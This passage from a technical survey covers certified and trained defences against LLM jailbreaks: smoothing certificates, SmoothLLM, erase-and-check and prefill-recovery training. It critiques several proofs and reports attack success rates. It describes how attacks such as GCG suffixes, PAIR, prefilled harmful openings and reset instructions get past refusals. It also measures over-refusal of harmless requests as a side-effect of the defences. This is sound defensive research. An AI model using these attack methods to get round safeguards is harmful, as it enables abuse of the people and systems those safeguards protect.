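$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. $R$ is the certified radius, the size of the largest change that the certificate covers. With only two classes, $p_B=1-p_A$ and the formula becomes $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

If $\sigma=0.5$, pixel values run from 0 to 1, and $f$ gives the same label to 90% of the noisy copies, the radius is $R=0.5\times1.28=0.64$. An adversary could move one pixel value by 163 steps out of 255, or 1,000 of them by 5 steps each, without changing the label. If 99% of the copies agree, the radius is 1.16.

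The proof works because moving the image by $\delta$ moves the cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$, and the old and new clouds overlap heavily when $\delta$ is small compared with the noise. In the worst case, the boundary between the two labels is flat and perpendicular to $\delta$. The original label then keeps a share $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\|\delta\|/\sigma)$ of the noisy copies, which exceeds one half whenever $\|\delta\|<R$. The argument doesn't depend on how $f$ works, so it applies to networks of any size.

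Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 noisy copies, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet picture. Even if every copy gets the same label, they can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that $p_A$ is at least 0.99993, which limits the radius to about $3.8\sigma$. On ImageNet they certified correct labels for 49% of pictures at a radius of 0.5 and for 12% at a radius of 3.

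### Deleting tokens instead of adding noise

Random deletion makes sense for tokens, unlike Gaussian noise. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, developed the method for images, against an adversary who changes a few pixels by any amount. They delete all but $k$ randomly chosen pixels, classify what is left, and take a majority vote over many such selections. On MNIST, keeping 45 of the 784 pixels gave about 97% accuracy, and they certified more than half of the images against any change to 8 pixels.

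The same proof works for a text of $n$ tokens and a classifier that chooses between refusing and complying. Suppose the adversary alters $r$ of the tokens. If a random selection of $k$ tokens misses all of the altered ones, the original and the altered text are identical after deletion, and the classifier must treat them alike. The chance of this is

$$\rho(r)=\binom{n-r}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

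In the worst case, the classifier complies on every selection that contains an altered token. If it refuses on a share $p$ of selections from the original text, it therefore refuses on at least $p-(1-\rho(r))$ of those from the altered text. The majority decision is certain to remain a refusal when

$$p-\big(1-\rho(r)\big)>\tfrac12.$$

Let the text have 100 tokens, of which 10 are kept. The selection misses the altered tokens if they all fall among the 90 deleted positions, so

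$$\rho(r)=\frac{90}{100}\cdot\frac{89}{99}\cdots\frac{90-r+1}{100-r+1}.$$

| Altered tokens | Chance of missing them all | Share of refusals needed on the original text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | above 60.0% |
| 2 | 80.9% | above 69.1% |
| 4 | 65.2% | above 84.8% |
| 6 | 52.2% | above 97.8% |
| 7 | 46.7% | impossible |
| 20 | 9.5% | impossible |
| 50 | 0.06% | impossible |

The certificate covers at most six tokens, even for a classifier that refuses on every selection from the original text. A better proof could not raise this limit without using more information about the classifier, because a classifier could comply whenever a selection contains a certain trigger token. With seven triggers in the text, it would comply on 53.3% of selections.

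A longer text doesn't help if the defender still keeps 10% of it, because the chance of missing all $r$ altered tokens is then at most $0.9^r$, which is below half once $r$ reaches 7. Covering a 50-token opening while keeping 10 tokens would take a text of about 750 tokens, and the classifier would have to recognize a harmful request from 1.3% of it. If half or more of the text is altered, no certificate is possible, because even a single kept token is altered at least half the time. Real requests are short; Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, counted an average of 16 tokens per request in AdvBench, a standard collection of 520 harmful requests. A 50-token opening after such a request makes up three quarters of the prefix, which is too much for a certificate.

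The certificate is also limited to token replacements. The proof compares two texts position by position, so inserting a token near the beginning counts as a change at almost every position, because it shifts everything after it. An appended suffix counts as a set of replacements only if the defender pads all texts to the same length with blank tokens.

### Radii reported for Llama-3

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) report much larger radii in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*. Their method deletes tokens only from the user's text, leaving the developer's instructions and the chat template intact. They also fine-tune Llama-3-8B on prompts with tokens deleted this way, so that it learns to recognize harmful requests from fragments.

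Their theorem certifies $r$ altered tokens when

$$p_A-p_B>1-2\rho(r),$$

but the last line of their proof gives a stricter condition,

$$p_A-p_B>2\big(1-\rho(r)\big).$$

Since $p_A-p_B$ can't exceed 1, the condition in the proof requires $\rho(r)$ to exceed one half. With two classes, the proof's condition is the same as Levine and Feizi's. The condition in the theorem, however, can hold even when $\rho(r)$ is tiny. The table lists the reported radii beside the largest that the proof allows for a text of any length. The last column gives the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%.

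| Share of tokens kept | Reported median radius | Largest radius the proof allows | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |
| 20% | 24 | 3 | 48.6% |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |

If each selection keeps 10% of the tokens and 28 tokens are altered, at most about 5% of selections contain none of the altered tokens. Cheng and colleagues describe a worst-case classifier that switches its answer whenever it finds a trigger token. This classifier would comply on about 95% of selections, so the vote would favor complying. At 70%, the setting they recommend, even a single altered token appears in 70% of selections, so the proof certifies nothing.

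Some of the reported figures exceed even what the theorem's condition allows. With 70% kept and all 100,000 samples in agreement, the limit is 7 altered tokens, but the paper reports an average of 14.6 for prompts attacked with GCG. The measured attack results don't depend on the certificate and may well be sound. GCG's success rate fell from 84.2% to 1.2% at the 70% setting, which is good evidence about GCG but doesn't guarantee robustness to other attacks.

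### SmoothLLM and fragile attacks

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, apply random changes and voting to whole chatbot answers. Their defence makes $N$ copies of a prompt and randomly changes a fixed share of the characters in each, for example by swapping them for other characters. The chatbot answers every copy, and a judge function $\mathrm{JB}$ assigns 1 to a harmful answer and 0 to any other. The vote is

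$$V=\mathbb 1\!\left[\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N \mathrm{JB}\big(\mathrm{LLM}(Q_j)\big)>\gamma\right],$$

where $Q_j$ is the $j$-th altered copy, $\gamma$ is normally one half, and $\mathbb 1[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't. The user receives one of the answers that agree with the vote, so a harmful answer gets through only if more than half of the answers are harmful.

This works well against GCG because its suffixes are brittle. With more than six copies and random swaps, GCG's success rate fell from 98% to below 1% on Vicuna and from 51% to below 1% on Llama 2. To turn this brittleness into a guarantee, Robey and colleagues call a suffix $S$ "$k$-unstable" if the attack fails exactly when at least $k$ of its characters change:

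$$\mathrm{JB}\big(\mathrm{LLM}([G;S'])\big)=0\iff d_H(S,S')\ge k.$$

Here $[G;S']$ is the harmful request $G$ followed by an altered suffix $S'$, and $d_H$ counts the positions at which two suffixes differ. Under this assumption, the probability $\alpha$ that one copy gets a harmless answer is the probability that at least $k$ of the random changes hit the suffix. The defence succeeds if at least half of the copies get harmless answers, which has probability

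$$\mathrm{DSP}=\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom Nt\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

The calculation is correct, but it covers only attacks that satisfy the assumption. With images, the defender measures $p_A$ on the original picture, and the theorem extends the result to every altered picture within the radius. The SmoothLLM formula instead starts from an attacked prompt and assumes that the attack is fragile. An adversary can look for one that isn't. The rephrased requests that PAIR produces keep their meaning despite a few typing errors, and SmoothLLM only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4. Robey and colleagues also tried a version of GCG adapted to their defence and found it no stronger than the usual one, but this tests only one attack.

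Taken literally, the assumption can hardly ever hold, even for GCG, because $S'$ may be any suffix of the same length as $S$. If two such suffixes both work for the same request and differ in at least $k$ characters, neither is $k$-unstable.

The guarantee does not cover prefill attacks. SmoothLLM changes only the prompt, so the adversary's opening to the response would follow every copy of the prompt unchanged, and all $N$ answers could be harmful.

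### Weaker assumptions

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested whether attacks really stop working after a fixed number of changes. On Llama 2 and Vicuna they found that success rates fell roughly exponentially and levelled off above zero. For GCG suffixes on Llama 2 with random swaps, their fitted curve is

$$\text{success rate}(k)\approx0.292\,e^{-0.376k}+0.013.$$

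They therefore assume only that an attack succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$ once the defence has changed $k$ or more characters of the suffix. This fixes the problem of the second working suffix, because random changes are very unlikely to produce it. If the prompt has $m$ characters, the suffix $m_S$, and the defence changes $M$ characters, then

$$\alpha\ge(1-\varepsilon)\sum_{i=k}^{\min(M,m_S)}\binom{m_S}{i}\binom{m-m_S}{M-i}\bigg/\binom mM.$$

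In the paper's worked example, an organization accepts $\varepsilon=0.05$, for which the fitted curve gives $k=6$. The prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and the defence changes 24. The probability that at least six of these changes fall in the suffix is 97.8%, so $\alpha$ is at least $0.95\times0.978=0.929$. The organization wants the defence to succeed 95% of the time, and the paper recommends ten copies. By the formula, three copies would exceed 95%, and ten give more than 99.99%.

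This confidence requires every suffix to fail with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ under random changes, but the fitted curve is an average over many suffixes. If 5% of suffixes survive almost any change and the rest always fail, the average success rate is again 5%, but voting does nothing against the durable suffixes, and the defence succeeds about 95% of the time instead of 99.99%. An adversary who can test suffixes in advance would use only the durable ones. Kumarappan and Mehrotra do exclude adversaries who adapt to the random copies during a query, and they note that the fitted curves may not hold for other attacks or larger models.

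*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) adds a repair step before the vote. The defence scrambles characters or words in each copy, then restores the copy to normal language by paraphrasing, translating or correcting its spelling. The repair step comes from SemanticSmooth, a defence that uses meaning-preserving rewrites instead of random characters and was introduced in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024).

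Their theorem drops $k$ and works directly with $\alpha(q)$, the probability that the chatbot refuses after a single copy has had a share $q$ of its text disrupted. The defence fails with probability at most $\eta$ if

$$\alpha(q)\ge\frac12+\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac1\eta}.$$

With $\eta=0.05$, the threshold is 0.89 for ten copies and 0.62 for 100. Lin and colleagues call the bound tight, but the exact binomial formula gives a threshold of about 0.70 for ten copies.

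The theorem makes no assumption about suffixes, so it holds for any kind of attack, but it leaves open whether $\alpha(q)$ is large enough for a given attack. To fill this gap, the paper assumes that refusals increase at some minimum rate $L$ as disruption grows, so that $\alpha(q)\ge\alpha(0)+Lq$. The paper describes $L$ as a Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz constant is an upper limit on how fast a function changes, whereas $L$ is a lower one. An attack that survives disruption has an $L$ close to zero. The new analysis therefore has the same limitation as the old one, though $\alpha(q)$ is easier to estimate than $k$ because one can measure it by sampling.

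The measured success rates on Vicuna fit this reading. The defences do best against GCG, whose suffixes are fragile, and worse against PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo, which write fluent prompts. The last column shows results for a PAIR attack run directly against the defended model. The results for SemanticSmooth and disrupt-and-rectify are for their stronger versions, in which a small trained network chooses the rewriting operation.

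| Defence | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | PAIR against the defended model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 98% | 80% | – |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 52% | 52% | 60% |
| SemanticSmooth | 2.2% | 22% | 44% | 28% |
| Disrupt-and-rectify | 0% | 20% | 38% | 22% |

### Erase-and-check

Kumar and colleagues obtain a guarantee that doesn't assume fragile attacks. Their method, erase-and-check, uses a safety filter, a separate classifier that labels a prompt as harmful or safe. For an adversary who appends up to $d$ tokens to a harmful request, the method works as follows:

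1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter again, then erase the last two, and so on up to $d$.
3. Block the prompt if the filter labels any of these versions as harmful.

If the adversary has appended at most $d$ tokens, one of the shortened versions is exactly the original request $P$. The method therefore blocks the attacked prompt whenever the filter would have caught $P$ on its own. For any distribution of harmful requests $\mathcal H$ and any suffix $s$ of at most $d$ tokens,

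$$\mathbb E_{P\sim\mathcal H}\big[\text{erase-and-check}(P+s)\big]\ \ge\ \mathbb E_{P\sim\mathcal H}\big[\text{filter}(P)\big],$$

where both functions equal 1 for "harmful" and 0 for "safe". The right-hand side contains no attack, so a defender can measure the guarantee on plain requests. With Llama 2 as the filter it is 92% on AdvBench. A fine-tuned DistilBERT, a much smaller language model, caught all 120 test requests, though a sample of that size is also compatible with a true rate of about 97.5%.

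The filter alone would give no such protection. GCG needed only 12 appended tokens to bring DistilBERT's detection rate down from 100% to zero.

The guarantee is stronger than that of smoothing because the method blocks a prompt if even one of its shortened versions is labelled harmful. Kumar and colleagues show that requiring a majority would limit the certificate to suffixes of at most $d/2$ tokens. An adversary gains nothing by making a harmless prompt look harmful, so only harmful prompts need a certificate, and the method can do without a majority.

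This requires additional filter calls, and their number depends on where the adversary may insert tokens. The counts below are for a prompt of 100 tokens and up to 20 inserted tokens.

| Where the tokens may go | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 1,811 |
| Scattered anywhere | more than $10^{20}$ |

Certifying against scattered insertions is impractical beyond a handful of tokens. Even on short prompts, allowing for six insertions took 28 seconds per prompt with DistilBERT. Kumar and colleagues also tested shortcuts, such as checking a random 30% of the shortened versions of a prompt. This detected more than 90% of GCG attacks but provides no certificate.

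Every additional call to the filter is also another chance to block a harmless prompt. If each call had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 21 calls would block about 2% of harmless prompts, and 1,811 calls would block 84%. Real errors are far from independent, and training the filter on shortened harmless prompts substantially reduces false alarms. DistilBERT still passed 98.3% of harmless prompts when the method checked blocks of up to 30 tokens.

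The certificate assumes that the prompt still contains the original request word for word, so it doesn't cover an adversary who rephrases the request. In the tests by Lin and colleagues on Vicuna, erase-and-check stopped GCG completely and reduced PAIR's success rate to 6%, but AutoDAN-Turbo still succeeded on 37% of requests. The theorem doesn't explain the low rate for PAIR, which is an empirical result.

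### A filter that reads only the prompt

Token deletion gives better certificates when the classifier receives fewer of the tokens that the adversary controls. An adversary who prefills controls only the opening of the reply, so the defender can give the classifier only the prompt. No response prefix can then change the classifier's decision.

The following guarantee is an inference from the definitions, not a published theorem. Let $F(x)=1$ if the filter blocks the request $x$, and $F(x)=0$ otherwise. If the chatbot's software adds nothing to the reply once the filter has blocked a request, then

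$$\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{w}\ \Pr(\text{harmful continuation}\mid x,w)\Big]\ \le\ \Pr_{x\sim\mathcal D}\big[F(x)=0\big],$$

where the maximum is over response prefixes $w$ of any length. The right-hand side is the filter's ordinary miss rate. A filter that catches 92% of harmful requests leaves at most 8% open to prefilling, whether the opening has 5 tokens or 5,000. This takes one filter call and no adversarial training. The guarantee is free in that sense, but it is no better than the filter. If the filter misses a request, the only protection left is whatever the chatbot itself has learned.

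Against an adversary who controls only the opening of the reply, the filter's robust loss equals its ordinary loss, so its robust and ordinary generalization gaps are also equal. The theorems about the extra data and capacity that robustness needs therefore do not apply, and there is no separate robust overfitting. All of these concerns return once the adversary can also rewrite the prompt. Combining the filter with erase-and-check covers part of that case. With 21 calls to the filter, the 92% guarantee holds against any prompt suffix of up to 20 tokens together with any opening of the reply.

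The argument doesn't help developers who release a model's weights. Anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave out the filter, so the refusal has to come from the weights. A company that offers prefill through its own servers can enforce the filter.

The guarantee also assumes that the harm is visible in the prompt. An adversary could send the prompt "Please continue" and put the whole request into the opening of the reply, for example as a title and the first step of some instructions. A filter that reads only the prompt would have nothing harmful to detect. A filter that also reads the reply could catch the request, but the adversary's opening would then be part of its input and could affect its decision.

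## Experiments that train models to refuse after a harmful opening

A model without a filter in front of it has to refuse by itself, even when an adversary has written the opening of its reply. Since 2024, several groups have trained models to do this, and attacks that use openings like those in training usually succeed much less often as a result. The methods differ mainly in how they choose the openings and how the model learns to return to a refusal.

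### Recovery examples

Most of this work builds on a method by Qi and colleagues. Their divergence measurements, described earlier, showed that safety training changed the model's predictions mostly at the first few tokens of a harmful answer.

To train the later tokens too, they took Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had already had safety training, and put together 256 triples of a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. They then fine-tuned the model to minimize

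$$0.2\;\mathbb E\big[-\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x,h_{\le k})\big]\;+\;0.8\;\mathbb E\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\big],$$

where $h_{\le k}$ is the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer, $x'$ is an ordinary instruction, and $y'$ is the original model's own answer to it. In half of the safety examples $k$ is zero, which gives a plain refusal. In the other half it is a random number from 1 to 100, which gives a recovery example. The refusal starts right after the cut, often in mid-sentence.

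After this training, the model differed from its base model much more at the later tokens of harmful answers. Prefill attacks that used 5 to 40 tokens of a harmful answer succeeded far less often.

| Length of opening | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The result at 5 tokens is striking because only 2.5% of the safety examples, about 6 out of 256, had an opening of one to five tokens. What the model learned from longer openings must have carried over to short ones. The test doesn't show whether it also carries over to openings longer than those used in training, since 40 tokens is well within the training range. Openings of hundreds of tokens still defeat some finished models.

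The training reduced helpfulness slightly, with the model's win rate against an older reference model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%. It also gave some protection against adversaries who control only the prompt, lowering GCG's success rate on HEx-PHI from 36.5% to 18.4%. This protection was weaker than the protection against prefilling. One likely reason is that the recovery examples all used plain requests, while GCG searches for a suffix that changes how the model processes the request.

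### Searching for the worst insertion point

Qi and colleagues choose $k$ at random, so their training minimizes an average over openings. Lyu and colleagues come closest to the min-max problem, because they search for a bad prefix before every update. They start with the same 256 triples. For each triple, they cut the refusal at 32 random positions and insert the first 50 tokens of the harmful answer after each cut. This gives 32 candidate prefixes, each of which reads like a refusal that switches to a harmful answer.

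For each candidate $s$ they compute the margin

$$\Phi_\theta(s)=\frac1T\log p_\theta(h_{51:50+T}\mid s)\;-\;\max_{c}\;\frac1{|c|}\log p_\theta(c\mid s).$$

The first term measures how likely the model is to continue with the next $T$ tokens of the harmful answer. In the second term, $c$ ranges over four short refusals, such as "I am unable", and $|c|$ is the number of tokens in each. Both terms are averages per token, so the margin compares two typical token probabilities. If these are 0.6 for the harmful continuation and 0.1 for the most likely refusal, the margin is $\log 6\approx1.8$. At another position, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 would give a margin of about 0.5. The search keeps the candidate $s^\star$ with the largest margin, and training then minimizes $-\log p_\theta(r\mid s^\star)$, the loss on the whole original refusal.

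The search scores five continuations for each of the 32 candidates, 160 in all, and finds the exact maximum among them. Unlike GCG, it doesn't need gradients to choose tokens. But it covers a narrow threat set, because the wording and length of the harmful span never vary, and a 300-token refusal has far more possible cuts than the 32 it tries.

Lyu and colleagues compared three ways of fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat for ten epochs. Clean training paired plain requests with refusals. Prefill training placed the 50 harmful tokens at the start of the reply, and insertion training used the search. The table gives attack success rates averaged over three runs.

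| Attack | Clean training | Prefill training | Insertion training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion, 25 tokens | 76.6% | 18.4% | 2.7% |
| Insertion, 50 tokens | 80.4% | 22.3% | 3.4% |
| Insertion, 75 tokens | 83.6% | 27.6% | 4.8% |
| Insertion, 100 tokens | 85.8% | 34.3% | 5.9% |
| Prefill, 25 tokens | 75.3% | 3.8% | 6.5% |
| Prefill, 50 tokens | 80.4% | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Prefill, 75 tokens | 81.6% | 13.2% | 13.5% |
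| Prefill, 100 tokens | 84.3% | 20.9% | 21.2% |

Prefill training transfers poorly to insertion attacks, even though the two attacks are very similar. Both put text from the same harmful answers into the model's reply, and the insertion attack only adds a refusal before that text. At 100 tokens, the insertion attack still succeeds 34.3% of the time after prefill training, compared with 5.9% after insertion training, so prefill training overfits to the prefill attack.

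Insertion training has no such advantage against prefilling. On Llama-2, it does slightly worse than prefill training at every length, although the differences at 50 tokens and above are within the variation between runs. On Llama-3.1-8B, it does better at 75 tokens (10.9% versus 20.6%) and at 100 (23.1% versus 29.0%), but on Gemma-2-9B it does worse at all four lengths.

An adversary who can prefill a reply can also begin it with a fake refusal, and can choose whichever attack works better. A fair summary of each defence is therefore its worse result, shown here for 100 tokens.

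| Model | Worse result after prefill training | Worse result after insertion training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 34.3% | 21.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.3% | 23.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 24.8% | 29.2% |

By this measure, insertion training is clearly better on the two Llama models and somewhat worse on Gemma. Mixing both kinds of example would be an obvious next step.

These success rates also understate what an adversary could do, because training uses the worst of 32 insertion positions, while the test attack tries only one random position per request. If an attack with a 5.9% success rate had that chance independently at each of 32 positions, trying them all would succeed on 86% of requests. The positions are surely not independent, so the real figure is probably much lower, but the tests don't measure the robust loss that training is meant to reduce. Scoring by refusal phrases also favours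 the defences, because both prefill and insertion training teach the model to produce such phrases.

### Does the search itself help?

Lyu and colleagues did not train a model on randomly chosen insertion points, so their gain over prefill training could come from the search or from showing the model harmful text in the middle of refusals. This is the most important missing comparison for the theory, since only the search makes the training adversarial.

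As a rough calculation, suppose a refusal has 300 tokens and the worst place to insert harmful text is among the first 10, where there is little refusal for the model to return to. A random cut falls there about 3% of the time, but at least one of 32 random cuts falls there about 66% of the time, and the search would then select it. Worst-case selection would therefore give the model about 20 times as much practice with openings that resemble prefills as random selection would. This could explain why insertion training holds up fairly well against prefilling even though it samples positions evenly. Recording which positions the search selects would be an easy way to check.

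*INSEP* provides a little indirect evidence, though it mainly targets an attacker who edits a model's weights to remove its refusals. At each training step, its adversary picks the harmful and harmless requests that are easiest to tell apart using the model's internal activations. An exact search did only slightly better than a cruder version that approximated the choice of harmful requests and picked the harmless ones at random. *INSEP* suggests that the randomness may have helped by adding variety. If the same is true of openings, training on a wide range of them may matter more than finding the very worst.

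### Attack success and over-refusal over ten epochs

To see whether long training makes refusals less robust, one has to test the model repeatedly during training. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, did this for ten epochs. Their method, DOOR, adds a second goal to recovery examples, which is to make the harmful answer itself less likely:

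$$-\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x,h_{\le k})\;-\;\frac2\beta\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(h\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(h\mid x)}\right).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The second term is small once the harmful answer is much less likely than it was before this training.

They propose DOOR as a replacement for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the gap between the refusal and the harmful answer. DPO multiplies its gradient by

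$$\frac{1}{1+(\rho_r/\rho_h)^\beta},$$

where $\rho_r$ and $\rho_h$ are the factors by which training has changed the probabilities of the refusal and the harmful answer. Once the refusal has gained a factor of 100 on the harmful answer, this weight is $1/11$, and learning slows down. DPO can also widen the gap by making the harmful answer less likely without making the refusal more likely. In the experiments, it left refusals after a harmful opening less probable than they were in the original model.

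A variant called W-DOOR also gives more weight to tokens that mark a switch to refusing, such as "cannot". It finds them by comparing the original model with a safety-trained one. A token that is 32 times as likely under the safety-trained model as under the original gets a weight of $32^{1/5}=2$.

Zhao and colleagues trained on 400 harmful requests and 400 ordinary instructions, then tested prefill attacks of 3 to 25 tokens on new requests. They measured over-refusal on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. The DOOR methods also use recovery examples.

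| Training | Prefill success, Llama-3-8B | Prefill success, Gemma-2-2B | XSTest refusals, Llama-3-8B | XSTest refusals, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 34.6% | 40.9% | 42.2% |
| Recovery examples | 7.1% | 1.0% | 39.6% | 40.0% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 6.0% | 45.6% | 43.8% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 0.9% | 40.7% | 40.7% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 0.5% | 44.0% | 44.0% |

Recovery examples alone account for most of the improvement. The additions in W-DOOR halve the remaining attack success rate on both models but raise the refusal rate on XSTest by about 4 points. Zhao and colleagues suspect that random cutting partly causes the over-refusal. If the cut comes before anything harmful appears in the answer, the example teaches the model to stop after harmless words.

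On Gemma-2-2B, most of the gain in robustness came in the first epoch. Later epochs brought small improvements, and Zhao and colleagues report no point after which attacks on new requests became more successful. Over-refusal often fell with longer training and did not rise, so the best combination of robustness and helpfulness usually came at the end of training. With W-DOOR, the success rate of prefill attacks and over-refusal fell together.

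This is the opposite of robust overfitting in images, and the difference is too large to be noise. When Rice and colleagues kept training their image classifier past its best checkpoint, robust error rose by 8 points, and a rise of that size would be obvious on a model that attacks break about 1% of the time. But training may have been too short for overfitting to appear. The model saw each request about 10 times in ten epochs, whereas in Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, accuracy began to fall after roughly 90 to 120 views of each image. The evaluation could also have missed overfitting, because the test requests came from the same 45 categories as many of the training requests, and because attack success can stay flat while robust loss rises.

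The over-refusal figures need some caution because Zhao and colleagues describe their test as 350 safe queries, but XSTest as published has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. If the count included some unsafe prompts, a falling refusal rate could partly mean that the models refuse fewer unsafe prompts. It would also help explain why the original models refuse about 40% of the time.

### Recovery by trial and error

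Recovery examples give the model a refusal to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model has to recover from the harmful opening without an example and gets a reward if it succeeds. Researchers have tried this mainly on reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. The harmful opening can appear in the chain of thought as well as in the answer, and an adversary can prefill the chain of thought.

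In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) first measured how strongly the opening of a chain of thought affects the answer. They gave a 32-billion-parameter model the first 200 words of reasoning written by a much less safe 1.5-billion-parameter model, and its share of safe answers fell from 72% to 35%. Giving the small model the large one's reasoning raised the small model's share of safe answers from 14% to 51%.

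The RECAP training method uses this effect in both directions. Half of the prompts it applies to begin with up to 500 words of misleading reasoning. For harmful requests, a weakly aligned model writes unsafe reasoning, and for harmless ones, an overcautious model writes reasoning that leans towards refusal. The reward depends only on the final answer, and the updates exclude the tokens of the injected opening. A model that always follows the opening loses the reward on both kinds of request. One that refuses everything loses it on harmless requests, which removes the trivial solution to the min-max problem.

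The learning algorithm, DAPO, samples a group of replies to the same prompt and compares their rewards. Reply $i$ with reward $R_i$ gets the score

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)},$$

and training makes the tokens of replies with positive scores more likely. If 4 of 16 replies are safe and earn a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0, each safe reply gets about $+1.73$ and each unsafe one about $-0.58$. If all 16 are unsafe there is nothing to compare, and DAPO drops the prompt.

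Reinforcement learning is a poor fit for the worst openings, because the model learns nothing from an opening if it never recovers from it. If the model recovers 10% of the time, a group of 16 samples contains at least one success about 81% of the time. At a 1% recovery rate, this falls to 15%. Supervised recovery examples, by contrast, produce the largest gradient when the model is most likely to continue harmfully. It would make sense to use supervised examples for openings from which the model never recovers and reinforcement learning for the rest.

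Results were strong on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The middle column gives results for plain DAPO training on the same prompts without injected openings.

| Share of good answers | Original | DAPO | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject, plain harmful requests | 57.8% | 96.8% | 99.7% |
| StrongReject with unsafe opening | 45.1% | 79.2% | 98.7% |
| WildJailbreak, disguised harmful requests | 24.4% | 72.9% | 88.8% |
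| XSTest, harmless requests | 90.4% | 78.0% | 91.9% |

Recovery training also improved results on disguised requests, which were tested without an injected opening, so it helped against adversaries who write only the prompt. Against GCG, 71% of answers were safe with plain DAPO and 88% with RECAP.

Peng and colleagues also varied the share of harmful requests paired with an injected opening. Safety rose at first, then fell as the share approached 100%, because a model trained with an unsafe opening for every harmful request did not learn to begin safely by itself. Injecting openings into half of the prompts gave the best balance. Qi and colleagues had also used plain refusals for half of their safety examples. Longer openings helped up to 500 words, but at 700 both safety and helpfulness declined.

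Tests during training again showed no robust overfitting. With an injected opening, safety on new requests was close to perfect within the first few hundred updates. Without one, RECAP began behind plain DAPO, kept improving after DAPO slowed, and ended well ahead. These curves are a tougher test than those of Zhao and colleagues because both the requests and the source of the openings were new. They don't include robust loss on the training requests, so they can't show whether a gap was developing between training and new requests.

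### Attacks designed for the defence

Peng and colleagues then tested the RECAP-trained models with two attacks meant to stop them from reconsidering. In one, they replaced the entire chain of thought with unsafe reasoning, so the model had to answer immediately. The 8-billion-parameter model still answered 98.1% of requests safely, and a 14-billion-parameter model 96.5%, compared with 70.3% and 73.5% under plain DAPO.

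In the other, they let the model recover, told it to ignore everything so far and start over, and then inserted the same unsafe opening again. After one, two and three rounds, RECAP was safe on 98.7%, 98.1% and 97.4% of requests, which means 4, 6 and 8 failures on the 313 requests of StrongReject. The number of failures is small but increases each round, and three rounds are too few to show where the increase would stop.

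Both attacks target the defence, but neither searches for an opening that works against it. The unsafe reasoning came from the same small model throughout, and the instruction to start again was one fixed sentence. An adversary with access to the weights could try thousands of openings and keep the best, as Lyu and colleagues do on a small scale during training. The results show good robustness to one source of unsafe reasoning, which is much weaker than robustness to the worst 200-word opening.

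### Where the openings come from

RECAP can use openings from quite different models. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters gave safe answers about 99.7% of the time after an unsafe test opening, whether its training openings came from a small Llama model or from a model in the Qwen family.

Other defences transfer much less well, and training against one attack can leave a model more open to another. *INSEP* tested seven defences on Qwen2.5-7B against weight editing and against prefilling with short agreeable phrases, such as an offer to help. Under prefilling, the undefended model scored 0.101 on a harm scale from 0 to 1. Two defences that train the model to keep refusing after an attacker has removed part of its internal activations raised the score to 0.302 and 0.528.

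*INSEP* had a harm score of 0.022. Its objective includes a term for refusing after an agreeable opening, with a new opening drawn for every prompt at every step. Latent adversarial training, which perturbs the model's internal activations, scored lower, at 0.002, but only 83% of its responses answered the question asked, compared with 99.5% for INSEP. Its low harm score may therefore partly reflect a damaged model. An automatic check keeps all test requests out of the training data, but it doesn't cover openings. Because agreeable openings tend to sound alike, the test is better evidence about new requests than about new openings.

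All these openings come from outside the model. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-ReSET*, argue that a model should practise on its own mistakes, because openings written in advance differ from what it really produces and become outdated as it changes. Their method works as follows:

1. The model reasons about harmful and harmless prompts as in ordinary reinforcement learning.
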